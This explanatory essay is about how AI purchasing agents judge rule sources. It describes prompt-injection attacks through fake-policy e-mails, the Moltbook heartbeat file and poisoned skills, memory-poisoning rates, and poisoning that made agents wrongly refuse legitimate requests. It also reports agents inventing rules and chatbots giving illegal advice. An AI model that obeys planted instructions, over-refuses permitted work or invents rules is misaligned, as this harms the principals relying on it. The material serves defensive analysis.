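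For a purchasing agent, the algorithm's most serious weakness is probably that it penalises every mistake equally, whatever the size of the order. Imagine a service that answers 50 questions about £200 orders correctly, while each of its two rivals makes five mistakes. The rivals' weights fall to 1/32 each. On the next question, about a £500,000 order, the service wrongly answers "permitted" because the supplier has paid it to. Its weight halves, just as it would for an error about a £200 order. It would still outvote both rivals on the next three orders, even if it were wrong every time.

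Blum describes an extension that gives each mistake a cost c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the advisor's weight by (1 − εc), where ε sets how fast the agent learns. If a mistake on the £500,000 order has a cost of 1, a mistake on a £200 order has a cost of 0.0004. With ε at 0.5, a rival keeps 99.9% of its weight after five small mistakes. The dishonest service can then no longer gain much trust by answering small questions correctly, but the agent also reaches the big order having learned almost nothing about which service to believe.

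### When nobody announces the rule

Skymeadow also makes the newcomer's task easier by having the chieftains state their rules aloud, so the newcomer only has to decide whom to believe. *Reading the Room*, an October study by Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), has no chieftains. A newcomer joins two established agents to discuss hard multiple-choice exam questions, and the two follow a hidden norm about how to write. The study uses 48 arbitrary norms, so no model can know from its training which one applies. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another exactly three paragraphs, and another the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others answer only "No response." If it complies, they share their reasoning, which improves the newcomer's exam results.

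Giving the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions did not help. It largely failed to follow the norms even when the model behind it was a version of Claude Sonnet, and its exam accuracy stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then tried four kinds of normative module, each of which edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble the other agents' messages.
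- Infer + Edit writes down a guess at the norm and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the group accepted with messages it refused.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each of the other agents seems to believe the norm is.

All four did better than memory alone, though the gains varied. Direct Edit was the most reliable, following the norm about 61% of the time. The choice of model behind the module mattered just as much. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano each averaged about 35%. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma but 6% with Qwen.

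Some of these failures have little to do with working out a group's norms, since a model can correctly identify the rule that it must write "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol, had an average success rate of 61%, compared with 17% for norms that required a word an exact number of times.

Another test is more worrying for an agent that learns by watching. Wynn and colleagues gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as adding stars or using the word "side". The modules copied these habits along with the norm, and modules that followed the norm better tended to copy more of them. In one case, where the norm was the lightning bolt, the module's written description of the norm also included stars, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements.

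The result for Direct Edit is weak evidence because the module is prompted to match the patterns in the other agents' messages, which it did. Contrastive and Theory of Mind provide better evidence. Both modules compare the newcomer's messages with those of agents who know the norm, and they still copied, though less. But copying everything is a sensible precaution when a refusal comes without a reason and the habits do no harm. To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Children in similar experiments stop copying pointless actions when doing so has a downside, but the modules mostly continued, and with Gemma 4 31B both exam accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

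The equivalent for a purchasing agent would be noticing that other buyers never order on Fridays, perhaps because a warehouse is closed, and treating this as a legal requirement.

The newcomer in these experiments was Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, and its two companions ran on GPT-5 Nano. Apart from the Claude Sonnet baseline, the study therefore provides little evidence of how a strong model would perform.

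### Stronger models in a café

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, published in November, tested stronger models. Their newcomer moves around a grid laid out as a public place, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. It has an errand, for example to order at the counter and then leave. A hidden norm governs the place, one of 50 in four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. Nobody may leave by the left door, for instance.
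- Procedure norms restrict how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of the queue at the counter, which may be a staircase or a zigzag.
- Allocation norms divide up shared resources, for example by giving each shirt colour its own seats.

An agent can always break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks it for one turn. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its current belief about it as it goes. Then it runs the errand again in fresh situations with that belief fixed. Li and colleagues set up these tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the errand without breaking the norm.

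Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the tests in the familiar café, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Four small open-weight models each scored 4% or less. In places it had not seen before, Opus 5 succeeded in 51.3% of the tests. The errands themselves were easy, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals if violations are ignored. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%.

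People can do the task. The best human result for each of 25 norms averaged 88%, although this doesn't measure how well the average person did.

The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief. It revised this belief only when it received a red cross itself.

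Li and colleagues also checked for the copying problem. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant, unpunished habit. The model kept a perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. This suggests that the wholesale copying in *Reading the Room* is partly a weakness of small models, or of the prompts. But the test used only norms the model already found easy, and the stronger models still invented rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the norm. For example, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added a compulsory exit route and some no-go areas.

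Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some norms and tested it on different norms from the same family. Its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### What this means for choosing a lookup service

Skymeadow's 90% score now looks like the result of an easy version of the task. The newcomer had a short list of chieftains, each with an explicit rule, and its critics could name the chieftain it had disobeyed. Models in the newer studies do much worse when they have to work out the rule from silence or a red cross, even though they are far more capable than GPT-4. Those studies don't include rival authorities, so they neither confirm nor overturn the finding that a module can choose between them. The models in *NormGym* also have successors, which may well score higher.

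The jump from 44.0% to 90.7% is a good argument for lookup services, since a capable model follows a rule far better when someone states it. But being told a rule doesn't help the agent decide which service to believe. If the agent has to learn that from sanctions, and learns mostly from its own, it will have to break some rules to find out who enforces them. In the orchard, breaking a rule leads to a scolding, but for the retailer it could lead to a tax penalty. The retailer would do better to name the official court register in the agent's instructions and let the agent learn from experience only how to rank the unofficial services below it.

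## Poisoned rule documents: fetched instructions, false policy pages and agent memory

The purchasing agent's instructions can tell it to trust one court register, but someone may still change the text it reads there. Thousands of agents took a similar risk several times a day on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

### Moltbook's standing instructions

Moltbook's main users were agents running on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer around the clock. These agents gain new abilities from skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. To have an agent join Moltbook, its owner sent it a link to the site's skill file. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the file as it stood on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. Its instructions were to download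 several more files and add an entry to the agent's list of recurring tasks. Whenever four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website "and follow it". Willison warned that this would go badly if the site's owner turned dishonest or somebody broke into the site.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the site shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. A copy saved on the owner's computer gave no protection, because the file told agents to overwrite their saved copies whenever a new version came out. The security company Snyk reprints that instruction in its report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026).

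Moltbook's operator was an authoritative source on how to behave on Moltbook. But an instruction to follow whatever the file contains also covers behaviour elsewhere, and many owners had given their agents access to private e-mail and other data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that the operator could have hijacked the site's entire user base, which they put at 1.5 million, but the real number at risk was much smaller. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that only about 17,000 people owned those agents and that anyone could register more with a simple script. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 33,790 active agents on the busiest day.

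Outsiders could change part of what the agents read. On 31 January, Wiz's researchers found that a key in the site's public code let anyone read and write the whole database, and they proved it by editing a live post. The site's maintainer closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the exposed data before then. Wiz does not claim that its researchers could alter heartbeat.md itself, but that file told agents to read the latest posts, so edited posts could reach them anyway.

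In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, Zenity Labs describes publishing posts that led agents to a harmless link. In less than a week, visitors from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries followed it. In earlier trials, agents had mostly ignored posts that looked like crude prompt injection, meaning planted text that makes an agent act against its principal's wishes. Posts that read like normal discussion of the agents' own settings worked better.

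The operator's own edits suggest how strongly the instruction files influenced agents. Around 1 March, the operator rewrote heartbeat.md to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616, although Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change. Other effects are weaker evidence that agents obeyed. New agents' first-day activity fell by 88% after the site introduced limits for them, but Moltbook's servers enforced such limits anyway. Cryptocurrency posts in the main forum fell by 83% after a ban, but total posts also fell, so their share of the forum only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%.

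### Rules files and skills

A false rule can reach an agent by three routes. Moltbook used the most direct one, a file that the agent loads as guidance. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that when an agent uses a skill, it loads the skill's written instructions into its context, the text the model works from. It may then run scripts or call tools with the agent's own privileges. A skill also has a short description, which the agent reads to decide whether the skill suits the task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that no mechanism checks whether the instructions match the description. A skill described as a VAT check for purchasing agents could therefore contain a line that exempts one supplier.

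Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. All 76 contained harmful code, such as code to steal passwords. A false rule about suppliers needs no code, so a malware scanner would not detect it. The count of 76 is therefore weak evidence of how many skills contain false rules.

Reviewers also have trouble with skills that load text from elsewhere while they run, because the agent may later follow different text from what they approved. On the marketplace ClawHub, 2.9% of skills loaded text this way. In an audit on skills.sh's *moltbook* (2026) page, the company Socket judged the heartbeat file harmless as written, but warned that an attacker who changed the remote copy might gain control of agents that loaded it automatically. The security scan on ClawHub's *Moltbook* page marked the skill as suspicious for much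 the same reason.

### Pages and messages that pose as policy

A false rule can also arrive in something the agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an e-mail. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business e-mails addressed to an AI assistant's user. The e-mails in each pair differed in a single clause. One claimed that company policy or an earlier agreement already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other made a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine.

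Two of Meta's injection detectors barely distinguished the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detectors received only the e-mail, and nothing in its wording was suspicious. Detecting the false claim would have required comparing it with what the user had allowed.

The false policy made only a small difference to the assistant's behaviour. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the e-mails with the false policy and 49.8% of those without it. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%.

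Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write e-mails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure, in up to three series of 15 attempts. The attacking model eventually obtained an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original e-mails. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best e-mails also worked on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

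So the purchasing agent may be more vulnerable to a page that fakes the retailer's approval than to a fake tax-office notice. It can look up the tax office's real position, but it may have no record of what the retailer's managers told each other.

### False procedures in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a false rule that gets into these notes can outlast the page it came from. Suppose the purchasing agent reads on a supplier's help page that buyers normally disregard judgments under appeal, and saves this as a standard procedure. Six weeks later it recalls the note while checking another supplier, and nothing in the note shows that the rule came from a supplier.

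Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how often this happens to OpenClaw and to Hermes, another agent program. Their benchmark has 3,240 cases. In each, the agent does an everyday task, such as reading a document or handling e-mail, with false guidance planted in the material. The researchers then check whether the guidance has entered the agent's memory. If it has, they open a new session, ask a related question and check whether the guidance affects the answer. Both programs ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

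| How the false guidance enters | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used later, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember it | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command triggered by a routine "yes" from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, so that it enters the agent's summary of the session | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
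| Plain statement of a fact or policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a task that the agent turns into a skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

An attack succeeds only if the agent both stores the guidance and later uses it. Multiplying the storage and use rates for each kind of attack, then averaging, gives a success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. For the plain statement of policy, which is closest to the supplier's help page, the rates are about 0.5% and 27%.

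Both programs used the same model, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and gives the model its saved notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its notes only when the agent decides to search them. Hermes also writes skills from its own experience and, according to Nous Research's *Skills System* documentation, can modify or delete any skill. An agent can therefore learn false rules through the same features that help it learn its job.

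The rates could differ with other models. Some tests, including those with e-mail and web pages, gave the agent the planted text directly and labeled it as outside material, whereas a real agent would have fetched it with a tool.

PromptArmor, the best of four detectors built for prompt injection, caught 67.7% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless material. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. Retraining the detectors on memory attacks did little to improve them.

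Dash and colleagues recommend checking what an agent writes to memory as well as what it reads. The program should record the origin of every note and restrict what the agent may save. For rules, a simpler option is to save only the address of the official source and the date, and look up the rule again when it matters. This takes an extra lookup, but it keeps a false statement on a supplier's page from becoming the agent's standing policy.

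### Poisoning that makes an agent refuse

The attacks so far try to make the agent do something forbidden, but poisoning can also stop it from doing permitted work. Noor and Jiang showed this in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026). They studied SED, a defence that learns from attacks. After each task, a judge model reviews what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, another step writes a security rule, which the agent receives in later tasks.

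Noor and Jiang planted an instruction in material that an agent read in a simulated office chat system. The instruction led the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly identified the harm and wrote a rule, but the rule was often too broad, treating membership changes in general as unsafe rather than only those requested by untrusted text.

Agents using Nvidia's Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people over ten runs, but only 18 after a single poisoned episode. Every poisoned run included at least one wrongful refusal. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts. The effect was milder in a second batch of runs, where agents completed 52% of the legitimate requests. Further normal use brought the success rate back to only about 60 to 65%.

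The attack also worked on GPT-OSS-120B, though less consistently. It failed on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 because they never followed the planted instruction, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. This doesn't show that SED would write a better rule if someone did fool these models. SED's judge also sometimes marked harmless acts as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same company, so an over-broad rule can arise without an attacker.

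Noor and Jiang tried two remedies:

- Giving the rule-writer a legitimate example alongside the attack raised the share of completed requests from 52% to 82% with Nemotron and from 44% to 72% with GPT-OSS-120B.
- Testing each new rule on made-up legitimate requests before saving it, and narrowing it if it blocked them, raised the share to 88% and 60%.

Neither remedy let the original attack through. Some refusals remained even when the stored rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

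A competitor may profit when an agent refuses in cases of doubt, which designers often treat as the safe choice. A rival of the retailer's supplier could stage a clumsy fraud involving a tax judgment, hoping the agent learns to refuse everyone with a tax dispute. The retailer might not notice for months, because refused orders produce little feedback.

### Signatures, pinned versions and second sources

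Digital signatures are the obvious defence against altered rule text. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and the agent checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if even one character has changed. On Moltbook, this would have protected agents against an intruder who could edit heartbeat.md but didn't have the key. A signature proves only who published a text, so it would not have protected them against the operator, who could have signed anything. Signing the file also would not have covered the posts.

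As early as 30 January, the writer of one Moltbook post asked for more than signatures. The writer called the skill file "an unsigned binary", meaning a program that nobody vouches for. According to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), which reprints the post, the writer wanted every skill to name its author, its auditors and those who vouch for it. The writer compared this to the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet. With such a chain, one can ask whether an auditor is independent, but the agent still has the original problem of deciding whom to trust.

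Pinning protects against a publisher who changes a text after someone has approved it. The principal reviews one version and stores its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, and the agent rejects any file with a different fingerprint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly advise developers to ship complete packages and leave updates to the marketplace. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that used Moltbook with a shared custom heartbeat file instead of the site's version. The file's first step still sent them to the live site, where anything they read could contain planted text.

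A pinned text also goes out of date. Moltbook changed its instructions six times in about five weeks. Suppose a tax rule changes every 60 days on average and the retailer reviews new versions every 14 days. A change then waits seven days on average for approval, so the agent uses an old rule about 12% of the time (7 ÷ 60). Weekly reviews would halve that share but require twice as many reviews.

Signatures alone don't solve this problem, because an old version still has a valid signature. An attacker who cannot forge a new rule may be able to serve last year's, which might, for example, not have counted judgments under appeal. Publishers can prevent this by including a version number and an expiry date in the signed text. The agent then rejects expired files and any version older than one it has already seen.

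It makes sense for the retailer to set the purchasing agent's instructions in advance, including which registers count and what a judgment under appeal means for an order. The agent would fetch only facts live, such as whether the appeal court has ruled, and accept only fixed answers like "liable", "cleared" or "pending". Someone who tampers with an answer could still cause a wrong order, but could not give the agent new instructions.

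Asking a second source is useful only if it didn't copy the first. Suppose both services approve 90% of allowed orders and 10% of forbidden ones, so that one "permitted" answer raises the odds that an order is allowed from even to 9 to 1. If the second service independently gives the same answer, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If it always copies the first, they stay at 9 to 1. If it copies half the time, they rise only to (0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.55), or about 15.5 to 1. Rules that tolerate a certain number of bad sources also lose much of their value when the sources share a fault.

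Agents on Moltbook often copied each other's posts. Zenity Labs noticed that other agents republished variations of its test posts, so an agent looking for confirmation could have found the same claim under several names. Popularity was also an unreliable check. Of the 35 upvotes on one test post, 14 came from Zenity's own accounts, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents coordinated campaigns capable of producing thousands of posts in minutes. An agent should trace a claim to the statute or judgment behind it, and count all the pages that rely on the same text as one source.

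### Whether prompt injection can ever be closed off

Most defences against prompt injection are meant to separate instructions from data, so that an agent obeys its principal and treats everything else only as information. In May, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that this can't fully work, because outside information often determines what the agent ought to do. If someone truthfully e-mails the agent that the head of department has approved a refund, the agent should take that into account. A defence that makes it ignore the e-mail blocks a legitimate refund.

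They back this up with a short proof:

1. Some claims remain that the agent cannot verify before it has to act.
2. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the claim is true and the act is proper. In the other an attacker made the claim up.
3. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it must act with the same probability, p, in both.
4. The attack therefore succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly blocks the proper act with probability 1 − p.

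The two error rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. An agent can still choose sensibly between them by comparing the cost of each error. If a false approval costs the retailer £30,000 and a wrongly refused order costs £500, acting on such messages is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 1.6% of them are false. But if it becomes known that the agent accepts such messages, more attackers will send false ones, and the share may rise above that limit.

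The proof does not establish that such pairs of situations will always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and list ways to tell the two situations apart, such as checking the sender's identity cryptographically, consulting outside records or asking the user. They argue that each check covers only some claims, and that attackers can keep inventing new claims. That is plausible for a general assistant that reads all kinds of mail, but less so for an agent with a narrow job and good registers to consult.

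Some of the paper's results are also more encouraging than its title suggests. In one test, an e-mail thread contained a task the user had authorised and a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did when the user stated that outside messages needed approval. The same statement reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%. However, no one was trying to deceive the models in this test, and the adaptive attacker's 96.7% success rate is a reason not to rely on a clear instruction alone. The same caution applies to the three models that resisted Noor and Jiang's planted instructions, because those instructions were not adapted to each model's refusals.

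Statutes and judgments are fairly easy to verify because they are public and the agent can check them at the source. Private permissions are harder to verify because no public register records them. If a message claims that the retailer's finance director approved an exception this afternoon, the agent has to ask the director through a channel the sender cannot write to, and hold the order until the director answers.

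## New York City's business chatbot: wrong answers from an official source

An agent that uses only official sources can still get a wrong answer, even when nobody has tampered with anything. In October 2023 New York City put a chatbot on its website so that small-business owners could check the city's rules. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a programme to bring city services together on one site, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. In its announcement, the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages for businesses.

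Reporters at The Markup, a newsroom that covers technology, tried it with questions an owner might well ask, and published the results in March 2024. Three of the answers appear again in their follow-up, The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024):

| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Can a business take a share of its workers' tips? | Yes | No. State labour law forbids employers to keep any part of them. |
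| Can a shop refuse cash? | Yes | No. The city banned this in 2020. |
| Can a landlord turn away a tenant who would pay with a housing voucher? | Yes | No, except in rare circumstances. City law bans discrimination by source of income. |

In all three errors, the chatbot said that something illegal was allowed, which is the expensive kind of mistake for a business that acts on it. It also made a mistake in the other direction. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, it answered "no", although tenants sometimes can. The reporters then asked the chatbot the identical question twice, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got.

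The reporters picked their questions, so their results don't give an error rate. They do show a problem that a printed list of rules doesn't have. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the city could not have listed its wrong answers or easily warned the people who had received them. When a state publishes a wrong entry in a tax table, everyone sees the same mistake, and one correction fixes it.

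### Disclaimers, an audit and a budget gap

Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the chatbot and kept it online. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had also started badly. The city changed the page to describe the chatbot as a beta product and to tell visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The chatbot still answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

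The new wording returned the work of checking answers to the businesses. TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law* quotes Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars, as objecting that having to ask one's lawyers whether an answer is right "defeats the purpose". An agent might miss the warning, or accept it on a company's behalf by clicking through a consent page without anyone at the company knowing.

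In March 2025 the city widened the chatbot's scope from business rules to government services in general. Nine months later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers. The office that ran MyCity rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, though most of the dispute was about contracts and project management.

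In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible budget saving and called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first report of illegal advice. The city had no financial reason to act sooner, because any business that followed a wrong answer would have faced the consequences itself.

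### Seven chatbots on how to vote

MyCity ran on a model from 2023. Models have improved enormously since then, but a test from October 2026 suggests that they still get changing local rules wrong. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned a study of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions were close to what voters type. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of a sample of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have made a voter miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

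Error rates varied widely between products. By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The products also gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Refusing to answer is safer than giving a wrong date, but the voter still doesn't learn the rule.

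Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave a more favourable account after the election. It reported in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, which is useful when the rules differ by state and change between elections. In separate tests, the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

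### Error rates in legal research tools

Legal research tools also give wrong answers, even though they search a curated database of cases and statutes before they respond. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such tools with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers in the US, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. In one answer, the LexisNexis tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The database contained the 2022 judgment, but the tool relied on an older one.

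Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, so their percentages are too high for today's products. In October 2025, the company Vals AI published a comparison that also included human lawyers. On 200 research questions, the lawyers scored 69% overall and four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. So a retailer that replaced its lookup service with a junior lawyer might not get better answers.

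None of these studies gives a separate error rate for forbidden acts, so the purchasing agent's owner would have to collect examples and test the service on them.

### Punishing people for following official advice

Suppose a bar owner had asked the city's chatbot whether owners can take a share of their workers' tips, been told "yes", and started taking one. Under American law, the outcome would depend mainly on who brought a claim against the owner and whether it was for punishment or for money.

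Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse for a crime, but the US Supreme Court has made an exception for people whom the government misled. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating Communist activity told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. When they refused, Ohio prosecuted them for contempt, because a state immunity law had in fact removed that right. The Court threw out convictions obtained this way, calling them "the most indefensible sort of entrapment by the State".

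*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) extended the protection to advice given on the street. State law prohibited demonstrations "near" a courthouse. The police chief of Baton Rouge told civil-rights protesters that they could stand on the far side of the road, about 100 feet from the courthouse steps, and the state later convicted their leader for demonstrating there. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that because "near" is vague, the law left officials at the scene some room to interpret it. The Court said that an official's permission to commit robbery, by contrast, would protect nobody.

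The Model Penal Code, a text that the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, turns the idea into a general rule. Under section 2.04, a person who believed that an act was legal has a defence after reasonably relying on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement must come from one of these:

- a statute or other enactment
- a court decision
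- an administrative order or grant of permission
- an official interpretation by the public body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law in question

The accused has to prove the defence. The code is binding only where a state adopts it, but many states have adopted parts of it, and New York's penal law contains a similar provision.

The bar owner would have trouble with the last item, because New York State's labour department enforces the rule on tips, while the chatbot belonged to the city. A shop that refused cash would have a slightly better argument, because the rule on cash is a city rule, though a different city department enforces it. Both would also have to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and after April 2024 its page carried a warning against doing so.

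People who interpret a statute themselves have even less protection. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), a federal prison guard carried a pistol in a Manhattan club, believing that the state's exemption for "peace officers" covered federal guards. The wording was unclear enough that the first judge agreed and dismissed the charge. But New York's highest court rejected his defence by four votes to three, because the statute had never permitted what he did. An agent that misreads a statute from a legal database leaves its principal in much the same position as the guard.

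### When the government's money is at stake

Claims for public money have gone the other way. In *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers asked a local representative of the federal crop insurer whether it would cover wheat they had sown where winter wheat had failed. The representative said yes, and the insurer accepted their application. When drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay because a regulation published in the *Federal Register* excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court sided with the insurer, five to four, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative is exceeding their authority. The farmers had almost certainly never seen the regulation, but its publication was enough to bind them.

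*OPM v. Richmond* (1990) involved an outdated rule. Charles Richmond, a retired welder on a federal disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much paid work he could do without losing the pension. Congress had tightened the earnings test several years earlier, but the office described the old test and gave him an old form. Richmond took the extra work and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows Treasury money to be spent only as Congress has provided by law. If an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had not authorized.

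These two decisions are hard on people who did what they could to find out the rule, as the four dissenters in *Merrill* recognized. The justification is that otherwise any careless or corrupt official could change the law by misstating it. A captured lookup service poses the same danger, so some limit on reliance protects the public as well as the Treasury.

A worker's claim for withheld tips falls outside both lines of cases. The worker didn't mislead anyone, so the city's mistake doesn't justify denying them the money. If the bar kept $10,000 in tips, it would owe the staff that amount, and New York law can add another $10,000 in damages unless the bar proves it had good reason to think it was complying. A saved copy of the chatbot's answer might help the bar avoid the added damages, but the bar would still owe the tips.

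### Air Canada's chatbot

A company that runs an unreliable chatbot has less protection than a government. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the site, which stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

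Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed Moffatt reasonable care, gave misleading information without taking that care, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on the information. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

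Small-claims rulings like the Air Canada one don't bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But New York City's commissioner for small businesses mentioned the case at a panel in March 2024, shortly before The Markup published its first report, and said, "That can't happen to government."

Moffatt's claim succeeded because the airline was telling its own customer about its own fares. A supplier's chatbot that misstates the supplier's payment terms to the retailer's agent would be a close parallel. A free chatbot that misstates tax law to strangers is a much weaker parallel, because its operator has no such relationship with them and has usually disclaimed responsibility.

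### Responsibility for an agent that believed its advisor

The retailer might try a version of Air Canada's argument and blame its own agent, which had queried a service, relied on the answer and placed the order with no employee involved. British regulators have already rejected this argument for agents that serve consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces a joint statement of 30 October by the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. They hold that an agent's autonomy does not lessen the responsibility of the firm that deploys it. Existing law applies to personal AI agents as it does to other products. In November the same regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

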